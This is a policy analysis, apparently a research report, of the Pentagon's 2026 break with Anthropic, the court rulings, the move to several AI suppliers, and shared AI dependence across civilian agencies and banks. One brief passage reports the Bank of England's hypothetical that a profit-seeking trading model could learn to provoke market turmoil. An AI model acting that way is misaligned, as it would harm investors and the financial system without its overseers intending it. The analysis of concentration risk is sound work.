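By late 2026 the US Department of War had agreements with at least seven companies to put their AI products on its classified networks, and its staff could choose among models from three developers for unclassified work. At the start of that year, its classified networks had depended on a single model, Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute with Anthropic over what the military could use Claude for, the department took a little over seven months to replace it. Two federal courts examined the dispute, so the change is unusually well documented.

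### Four awards, one model in use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department also cleared the company for Top Secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Anthropic's models were the first from any frontier developer on classified military networks.

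On 14 July 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the four would help it develop AI agents for national security work, though the department did not specify the missions. Doug Matty, then its chief digital and AI officer, spoke of using the technology for warfighting, intelligence and business systems. One contract could therefore put the same developer's model into both military and administrative work. xAI won its contract shortly after an update had made its model, Grok, produce racist and antisemitic comments, and a customer with only one model has to wait for the developer to fix a problem like that.

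The four awards did not give the department four models it could use for classified work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Getting a new company's products onto secret and top-secret networks used to take 18 months or longer, according to The Indian Express, citing Reuters. A rival that started when it won its award could have expected to finish around January 2027.

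Unclassified work moved faster. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By 1 May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used the platform.

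### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The dispute began with the plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic already restricted military customers less than ordinary ones, allowing them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but still barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

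Negotiations continued through the winter. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services. After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant departing from a general rule.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Michael. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's testing had not shown Claude to be reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection against them. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

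The department objected to letting a company decide which lawful operations its product could support. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception, which he took as a claim to the right to approve operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a contractor, had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Joel Thayer, who supported the government in court, argues that the armed forces cannot plan with confidence if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over its lawful uses. His argument appears in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank.

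This argument is serious because an officer in the middle of an operation may not know whether a new task counts as autonomous warfare under a company's policy. But the department had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work while such limits were in place, and it recorded no supply chain concern about the company before March 2026.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, thought these threats hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

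Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Department of War and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. In a memorandum justifying it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

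### Two courts, two laws

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar risks from "any person". This difference helps explain why the company won in one court and lost in the other.

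Anthropic first asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, submitting evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges refused on 8 April. They were unwilling to manage how the department obtained vital AI during a war in order to spare one company a financial loss.

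Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, had given it no chance to respond first, and had violated section 3252. Much of the technical evidence went unchallenged. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it. To update a model, Anthropic must deliver a new one, which the department and its cloud companies test before anyone relies on it. By the end, the government's lawyers conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. This greatly weakens Michael's warning that Anthropic might switch Claude off in mid-operation. Lin added that the department was free to choose another vendor, but she found the attempt to cut Anthropic off from the rest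 of the government and from the department's contractors unlawful.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion considered how Anthropic trains Claude, before delivery, to refuse certain tasks and to follow a set of principles that the company calls a constitution. This training stays in the weights wherever the model runs. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also accepted that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, by this reasoning, a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. The majority also held that the department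 had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

The evidence of refusals looks weaker in the California record. The example that government lawyers cited there came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Claude rejected some prompts from the agency's staff, who were using the ordinary commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem.

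Still, Lin's findings do not remove the dependence Katsas identified: even when a ministry runs its own copy of a model, every answer reflects decisions the developer made in training. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. The department replaced Anthropic's decisions with OpenAI's or Google's when it moved from Claude to ChatGPT or Gemini.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). A week later Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, among others (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it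 on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The court had announced no decision by late November. Until it decides, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures. In a television interview on 20 November, Michael still maintained that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Those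 exclusions are much broader than the two limits at issue in court.

### What it took to replace Claude

Hegseth's order gave the military six months, until 27 August, to stop using Anthropic's products. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove them within 180 days, by 1 September. By September the deadline had moved to the end of that month. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the department announced that it had stopped using the products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which reprints a BBC report. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* carried the same confirmation from a spokesperson.

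The timing may have caused part of the delay. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set his deadline, so the military had to replace Claude while using it in a war. People familiar with the work told the BBC that staff had relied on Claude to sort through vast amounts of information during operations against Iran, and had kept using Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

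The department's own procedures had slowed switching, and officials sped them up. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with seven companies to put their products on its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Other counts of the May agreements include eight companies. Newer AI firms told Reuters that the military was now getting them onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. The new figure comes from companies that benefited from the change, but the old one matches how long Anthropic's vetting took.

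If three months is now normal, the department can change suppliers much more easily, but it has less time to find faults. The California ruling describes security tests and independent evaluations of each new Claude model before the department approves it for operations. A shorter process could still include all of these, with more staff or less waiting, but the companies' accounts don't show whether it does.

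After a model is approved for the network, staff still have to make it work in the systems they use every day. The hardest of these was probably Palantir's Maven, where analysts organise satellite images and drone footage. Operators then fed this material to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, and officials often used the results in one-page briefs for their superiors. If staff switched to another model, they would have to retest any instructions written for Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the slow removal showed that these systems are "not just plug and play".

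Accounts differ on whether Maven had stopped using Claude. Michael said on 10 September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, and that Palantir's part had moved "months ago". Several of the BBC's sources said that Claude was still embedded in Maven at the start of October. Michael had a reason to report good progress, while the sources were mostly anonymous and may have seen only part of the system. Toh and Mullins wrote on 26 October that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

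Users also disagree about the models' quality. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters in the spring that they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives. By September Michael was saying that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than either. Neither side offered test results.

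One official complained to Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He attributed the gap to limits in GenAI.mil, which at the time did not let him build agents or connect the platform to his inbox. Users of any model on the platform would have met the same limits, so a ban on Claude explains little of the gap.

In the spring of 2026, the government evidently did not think another supplier could replace Anthropic in the most advanced cyber work. In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find software flaws. The National Security Agency began using it around then, according to news reports in the California court record. Michael said in May that Mythos was a "separate national security moment" that did not change his view of the company.

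The move was also easier than it could have been because Anthropic offered to help and the department kept working copies of Claude that the company could not shut down. Seven months is therefore a poor guide to how long the armed forces would need in an emergency. They might move faster under pressure, or have to manage without these advantages.

### What several suppliers achieve

Officials have given several reasons for using more than one developer. Michael said in September that the lead in AI changes every month, so a military with a single model may be left with one that has fallen behind. A department spokesperson has said that the new arrangement prevents "vendor lock". Officials also want to match models to missions, since one may be faster and another better at analysis. Michael has also argued that one private company should not control the rules and policies of the US military.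 These reasons concern performance and bargaining power rather than hidden faults or secret loyalties, which are the main reasons Forethought gives for having several developers in a military.

The number of suppliers depends on what one counts.

| Arrangement | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Awards of up to $200 million each | July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| GenAI.mil at its opening | December 2025 | Google |
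| Classified networks before the dispute | Early 2026 | Anthropic |
| New agreements for classified networks | 1 May 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX |
| GenAI.mil after expansion | 31 August 2026 | Google, OpenAI, xAI |

The seven companies do not provide seven independent base models. Amazon and Microsoft are also cloud companies that host other developers' products, and Nvidia is best known for its chips, although all three also train models. Staff may use an even narrower range. The BBC's sources said that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely than before. If most staff settle on one model, the department could again depend on it, with backups that are rarely used.

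The department has backup AI suppliers but has not assigned them to separate functions. If ChatGPT fails, a logistics officer on GenAI.mil can switch to Gemini and keep working, perhaps less well. On that platform, ChatGPT is meant to support planning, policy, logistics and administration, and the other models serve the same users. The agreements also leave these developers free to sell to the treasury and the tax office.

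Hegseth's January order requires the same "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. A developer can no longer sell to the department on condition that the military keep its models out of certain operations, and one that insists can expect to be replaced by a rival. If a commander orders something legal but dangerous, every supplier's contract permits it, which limits how well having several suppliers could contain misuse. Supporters of the policy would fairly reply that elected leaders and courts should set those limits, not a company's terms of service. But this makes the limits depend on the law, and Amodei's complaint was that surveillance law has not caught up with AI.

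Trump's order showed another weakness of sharing a developer between military and civilian agencies. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, but within about a week the Treasury had also stopped using Claude, and agencies as different as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs were withdrawing it. If Anthropic had supplied only the armed forces, the dispute would have disrupted only them. Having several suppliers at the Pentagon does not help a civilian agency that loses its model over a dispute it had no part in.

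The department also still depends on Palantir. Toh and Mullins note that taxpayers funded Maven's development, yet Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The platform holds the data and connects the models to it, so replacing Palantir could be harder than replacing Claude was. Palantir itself replaced Google, which withdrew from Project Maven, the programme that led to the platform, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Since then, Maven has become part of many targeting operations, and some allies also use it. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity to run key parts of this infrastructure, above all the data systems, and to accept the inefficiency and upfront cost.

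Congress has so far left the number of suppliers to the department. In October a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill that would direct the secretary to set reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reporting might reveal problems with a shared model sooner, but it would not by itself add a supplier. Such measures are usually enacted through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. Negotiators were still working on the fiscal year 2027 version in the second half of November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections.

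Both chambers' drafts would give the armed services more freedom to repair their own equipment, responding to a long-standing complaint about dependence on manufacturers. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, doubted that major reforms of this kind would survive, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Using several AI developers, meanwhile, remains the department's own choice, which a later secretary could reverse in favor of a single supplier.

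## Do civilian agencies and banks rely on the same AI developers as the military?

Civilian agencies and banks mostly rely on the same AI developers as the military. The Pentagon offers its staff models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on GenAI.mil, and all three companies have agreements that let any federal civilian agency buy those models at a discount. Anthropic sells to civilian agencies but no longer to the Department of War. This is the closest thing the United States has to a separation by function, and it resulted from a dispute rather than a plan. Large banks also use OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Financial regulators have worried for years about many institutions depending on the same few suppliers, but their powers cover only the financial system.

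### One catalogue for every agency

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from. In August 2025 it added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of such contracts. The next day it announced a deal with OpenAI under OneGov, an initiative to buy technology centrally (GovExec, 2025).

At first, OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 a year and Google charged each agency $0.47, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. GSA added Meta's Llama models in September (GSA, 2025). In Nextgov's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026), Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the deals mainly as a way to draw agencies' attention to their options.

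In autumn 2026 the trials began to turn into regular supply contracts. OpenAI's new agreement took effect on 1 October and takes 50% off the price of tokens, the units of text by which developers measure use. Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase, days before its $1 offer expired (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). GSA's guide for agencies, *Buy SI*, last updated on 25 November, lists OpenAI's discount as ending in December 2028 and Anthropic's in January 2029. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI.) Google, xAI and Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, still charge less than a dollar per agency, but their offers end in February or March 2027.

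An agency that pays 47 cents for an AI model has little reason to consider what it would cost to stop using it. By the time the price rises, its staff may have built so much on the model that they are locked in, even though the new contracts let agencies pay only for what they use.

GSA credits the AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings and says they widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, though access doesn't show how much employees use the tools. The agreements offer every agency the same short list of developers. The OpenAI and Anthropic deals also cover state, local and tribal governments, which run much of the benefits system. GSA does not assign different developers to different agencies, such as one to the tax office and another to the housing department.

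GSA also runs USAi, a platform it opened in August 2025 so that agencies could try several models before buying. An earlier GSA chatbot, GSAi, already let the agency's own staff choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, FedScoop reported. A platform like this makes redundancy easier, because an office that has tested a second model can switch to it sooner. But it may not increase separation, because if twenty agencies run similar tests on it, many of them will probably choose the same model.

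### Who sells the model to the agency

Much of this buying does not appear under the developer's name. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, ordered Claude from Carahsoft, a reseller, in May and July 2026. Other agencies get access to a model through a cloud company. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic sold to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while waiting for their own security approvals.

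This leaves a large gap in the records. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing by the research service of the US Congress, Harris and Cho found one contract with Anthropic on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending record. It was an $18,960 award from the State Department. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. That figure is the company's own and mixes all levels of government, but searching a contract database for the company's name would turn up far fewer organisations.

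Cloud platforms also make it harder to change suppliers completely. Agencies that build their own tools can get Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. An agency that switched from Claude to Gemini on Vertex AI would change its base model but still depend on Google for the underlying infrastructure.

### What the buying rules ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, sets the rules for AI purchases by civilian agencies. Its 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". The memorandum applies to contracts put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them.

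Before buying, an agency has to research the market, and OMB wants it to look for suppliers that have never sold to the government. Where practicable, the agency should have suppliers demonstrate their products in conditions close to those on its own network, and use the demonstration to identify anything that would make switching suppliers expensive. The contract has to set out who owns what. The agency must be able to keep using the parts it needs for as long as it needs them, and the supplier may not train commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its consent. According to an analysis on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses, OMB also recommends terms on knowledge transfer, moving data and models elsewhere, licences and clear prices.

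If agencies followed all of this, the claims office in the three-ministries example could move to another developer without losing its records or adaptations. But the memorandum covers each agency's relationship with its own supplier, so every agency could comply fully and still buy the same model.

OMB's rules also leave out the military function almost entirely. They do not cover AI in national security systems or apply to the intelligence agencies. They also exempt common commercial software with some AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text, and AI that a contractor happens to use while doing a job. A benefits office would therefore have to consider lock-in when buying a chatbot, but not when its office software began drafting letters with a model from the same developer.

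Some of the advice encourages agencies to coordinate. OMB asks them to standardise contract terms where possible and to share negotiated prices and the tools they have built. GSA recommends relying on security approvals that other agencies have already granted, to save money. This does save money, and a small agency could hardly afford to vet a frontier model by itself, but it also gives an advantage to any developer that another part of the government has already approved.

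### What happened to civilian users when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

After President Trump's February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA removed the company from USAi and its catalogue. A federal judge blocked the order on 26 March, and GSA put Anthropic back.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a civilian agency, gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025, after the $1 offer, and switched it off when the order came. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its internal chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini.

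HHS then went back to Claude. In October 2026, with the $1 deal about to end, it announced that it would give Anthropic a contract without competition because only Claude could meet its needs. Those needs included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis, which every large developer's product can do in some form. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, took the notice as an admission of dependence. She thought that if switching had become too painful, the department had negotiated badly despite plenty of warnings.

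HHS replied that the contract was a six-month bridge to keep a vital service running while it arranged a longer-term deal. It plans to hold a competition and sign up several suppliers. In FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*, David Timm, a lawyer who handles disputes over government contracts, doubted that continuity justified the contract, because HHS had already lost Claude once that year and had managed to "muddle through", presumably on other models.

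Timm's point is reassuring about redundancy, because HHS, a large department, lost its model overnight and kept working. But HHS mostly used Claude to advise and draft, so its staff could take the work back or paste it into another chatbot. An agent that approved payments would have been harder to replace in a day. The department's later behaviour is less reassuring. It had a working substitute, and the cheap deal had a published end date, but it still asked for six more months.

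A second interruption that year came from the Department of Commerce and did not involve the Pentagon. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, away from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response, according to Harris and Cho. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Most users could presumably fall back on older Claude models during those 18 days, but the episode shows that one export order can take a model away from every function that uses it, in government and outside.

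Since then Claude has spread quickly in civilian agencies. The Department of Energy's top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it. Anthropic reports that use in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, and that weekly users of its government product rose about eightfold from February, the month of the ban. It also says a federal security team used Mythos to find and fix a flaw that could have let an intruder take over a critical system, and that a human tester had missed a month earlier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims and does not name the agencies, but the claims are consistent with what HHS and the Department of Energy have said in public.

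Anthropic, a frontier developer, now serves civilian agencies but is shut out of the military. A new secretary could bring its models back with little technical work, because some Claude models are still approved for the Department of War's sensitive unclassified data on Amazon's government cloud. All three developers on GenAI.mil also sell to civilian agencies, so the separation applies in only one direction.

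### Data and integrators

Using different developers would help less if agencies combined their data, and federal policy has moved toward combining it. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on eliminating information silos. It requires agency heads to give officials whom they or the president designate full and prompt access to all unclassified records, data and software systems, as far as the law allows. Agencies must also let unclassified records be shared and merged across agencies. The order also covers data from state programmes that receive federal money, even when a private company holds the database.

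The stated purpose is to find waste, fraud and abuse, and separate databases do hide some fraud. A pension office cannot tell that a claimant has died if the death is recorded only in another agency's files. But separate databases also limit how much a leak can expose. If the claims system in the three-ministries example could query merged tax and health records, a trick hidden in a benefit claim would expose those records too, whichever developer had made the model.

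The order leaves classified records outside the general sharing rule, which keeps most of the information that matters in war separate. Payroll, personnel files and purchasing records at the Department of War are largely unclassified, so the rule treats much of the department's administrative work like that of civilian agencies.

Palantir is the integrator that works across most functions. It supplies Maven to the military, and in the summer of 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts with the company into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Palantir also supplies HHS, and in April 2025 the immigration enforcement agency ICE gave it a contract worth about $30 million for a system that tracks people through the deportation process. In May 2025 Fannie Mae, the government-controlled company that buys and guarantees American home loans, hired it to detect mortgage fraud.

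The New York Times reported that month that at least four federal agencies were using Palantir's Foundry software, and that it could make their data easier to combine. Palantir denied building a master database on Americans and said that each customer controls its own data. Both accounts can be right, because separate installations of Foundry do not exchange data by themselves. But two agencies that organise their records in the same product would find it much easier to connect those records if a president told them to.

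### Britain buys the same way

The United Kingdom has agreements with several AI developers but has not divided functions among them. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 about using AI in public services, and another with OpenAI that July. The OpenAI memorandum lists justice, education, and defence and security among the areas to explore, so it covers both administrative and military functions. Neither memorandum is legally binding or commits the government to buy anything.

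The British government made its purchases separately. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had chosen it to build an assistant for GOV.UK, the state's main website, starting with help for people looking for work. The government built a set of tools called Humphrey for its own staff. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that these tools used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the government bought on a pay-as-you-go basis through existing cloud contracts so that officials could swap one for another. This arrangement also provides redundancy, perhaps in a better form than the American one, because the government owns the tools its staff use and can change the models they run on.

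Britain looks much like the United States at the integrator layer. A group led by Palantir won a £330 million contract in 2023 to connect the data of hospitals in England's National Health Service. The Ministry of Defence, already a Palantir customer, signed a strategic partnership with the company in September 2025.

### Banks

Banks use AI models from some of the same developers as the Pentagon. Morgan Stanley's financial advisers have had an assistant built on OpenAI's models since 2023. NatWest, a British bank, announced a collaboration with OpenAI in March 2025. JPMorgan Chase built its internal platform, LLM Suite, on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Deutsche Bank uses Google's Gemini in a tool for its research analysts, and Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's state investment fund, uses Claude. Some of these firms have more than one supplier.

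In November 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, reported that three quarters of the firms that responded to their survey already used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. Supply was most concentrated in cloud services, where the three most-named suppliers made up 73% of those that firms listed, compared with 44% for models and 33% for data. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey is now two years old, and AI agents have spread since, so the 2% figure is probably the most outdated.

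Regulators worry about these suppliers for two reasons. The first is loss of service. If many banks run fraud checks through one company and it fails, they all have to hold payments or let them through unchecked. The second is that funds using the same model may all trade the same way, even when the model is working normally. Suppose a bad inflation figure comes out and twenty funds ask the same model what to do with their government bonds. If the model advises selling, the price falls. The fall feeds into the next round of advice, and the funds sell more. Twenty different models or human traders would be more likely to disagree, and some would buy.

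Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey made this argument in 2020, in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, before general-purpose chatbots existed. Gensler, then a professor at MIT, later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They expected firms to converge on similar models and the same large sources of data. They also described an "apprentice effect", in which the people who build the models make similar choices because they studied the same methods in the same places. A rule that forced banks to use different developers would not remove this effect. They thought regulators' existing rules on models would also fall short, because those rules apply to each firm's model separately, and a model that is sound for one fund can be dangerous when everyone uses it.

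Official bodies have since adopted much of this. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Its main concerns include dependence on a few suppliers, more closely correlated markets, cyber attacks, and poor control of models and data. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, added a concern about lending. If banks that use similar models all underestimate the same risk, they will all make the same bad loans and suffer losses at the same time.

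The committee also raised the possibility, related to misalignment, that a profit-seeking trading model might learn that its profits rise when markets are in turmoil, and then act in ways that make turmoil more likely without anyone intending it. The Bank said this could happen with more autonomous systems but did not claim to have seen it.

None of these bodies has pointed to a crisis caused by shared AI models. The FSB's next report, in October 2025, covered how to monitor for one and found that most authorities were at an early stage. They lacked data comparable across countries, and firms did not always know which models their suppliers used. A bank that buys fraud software may not know that its competitor's credit software runs on the same base model. Experiments on how often different models make the same mistakes are better evidence on herding than anything the regulators had then.

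### Two regimes for critical suppliers

Financial regulators, unlike the rest of government, have a legal procedure for identifying suppliers on which too many institutions depend. The European Union's procedure is in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025.

Each financial firm in the EU must keep a register of its contracts for digital services, including the important subcontractors behind them, and report it to its national supervisor. Before signing a contract for a critical function, the firm must consider whether it is becoming too dependent on one supplier, and it must have a plan for leaving. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities combine the registers to find suppliers whose failure would damage the whole financial system, taking into account how many important firms rely on each supplier and how hard it would be to replace.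 They designate those suppliers as critical and assign one authority to oversee each.

The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. It can fine a company up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day it refuses to cooperate, for up to six months. If a company rejects a recommendation, the overseer cannot fine it but can publicise the refusal, and as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to suspend the service.

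The authorities published their first list of companies under direct oversight in November 2025. The 19 companies included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and several telecommunications and data-centre firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral were not listed. Their omission fits the criteria, because many banks get their models through the big cloud providers and AI was not yet essential to much of what banks do. The first round of direct oversight therefore covered the infrastructure that AI models run on, but mostly not the models themselves.

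In Britain, a 2023 law lets the Treasury, after consulting the regulators, designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. A designated company has to report serious incidents, test how it would cope with a severe disruption and assess itself every year. The regulators can give it orders and, in the extreme case, forbid it to serve financial firms. These powers are stronger than DORA's, but the Treasury had still not designated any company by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained about this and accused the authorities of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance.

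Neither regime limits a supplier's market share or requires banks to use different models. DORA comes closest by requiring a bank to consider concentration, but the bank can reasonably conclude that the most popular supplier is also the safest one for it. Neither regime covers who else a supplier serves. If a dispute over weapons led a government to ban a developer, as it did in February 2026, a European bank's exit plan would help it cope, but financial supervisors would have had no reason to expect the dispute.

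### The overlap

The table shows which of the main companies have customers in each of the three functions. It covers American government customers, and banks and other financial firms in any country. It includes only arrangements that a customer, supplier or regulator has announced. "Unconfirmed" means there is no public record of an arrangement. This is weak evidence that a company has no customers there, because agencies and banks often buy through resellers and cloud providers.

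| Company | Military | Civilian administration | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GenAI.mil; classified networks | GSA agreement to December 2028 | Morgan Stanley, NatWest, JPMorgan Chase |
| Google | GenAI.mil; classified networks | GSA agreement to February 2027 | Deutsche Bank; cloud business on the EU's critical list |
| xAI (SpaceX) | GenAI.mil; classified networks | GSA agreement to March 2027 | Unconfirmed |
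| Anthropic | Excluded; use ended by October 2026 | GSA agreement to January 2029; HHS, FCC | JPMorgan Chase, Norges Bank Investment Management |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | Llama available through GSA since September 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Perplexity | Unconfirmed | GSA agreement to March 2027 | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft | Classified networks | Has supplied OpenAI's models through its cloud | On the EU's critical list |
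| Amazon | Classified networks | Supplies Claude through its cloud | On the EU's critical list |
| Palantir (integrator) | Maven; Army agreement | HHS, ICE | Fannie Mae |

OpenAI, Google, Palantir and the two cloud companies have confirmed customers in all three columns. A gap for Meta is even weaker evidence that its models aren't used than a gap for the other developers, because anyone can download Llama and run it without a contract.

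A contract also reveals little about how much a customer relies on a model. Morgan Stanley's advisers could go back to searching for documents themselves if OpenAI's service stopped, but an analyst using Maven during a war could not do without it so easily. To judge how far the three functions could fail together, one would need to know which tasks each model performs, which version is in use, and whether staff have practised with a substitute. DORA's registers contain part of this information for European banks. GSA lists what agencies may buy, and the Pentagon publishes the names of its suppliers.

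## What do constitutions and divided armies show about splitting power?

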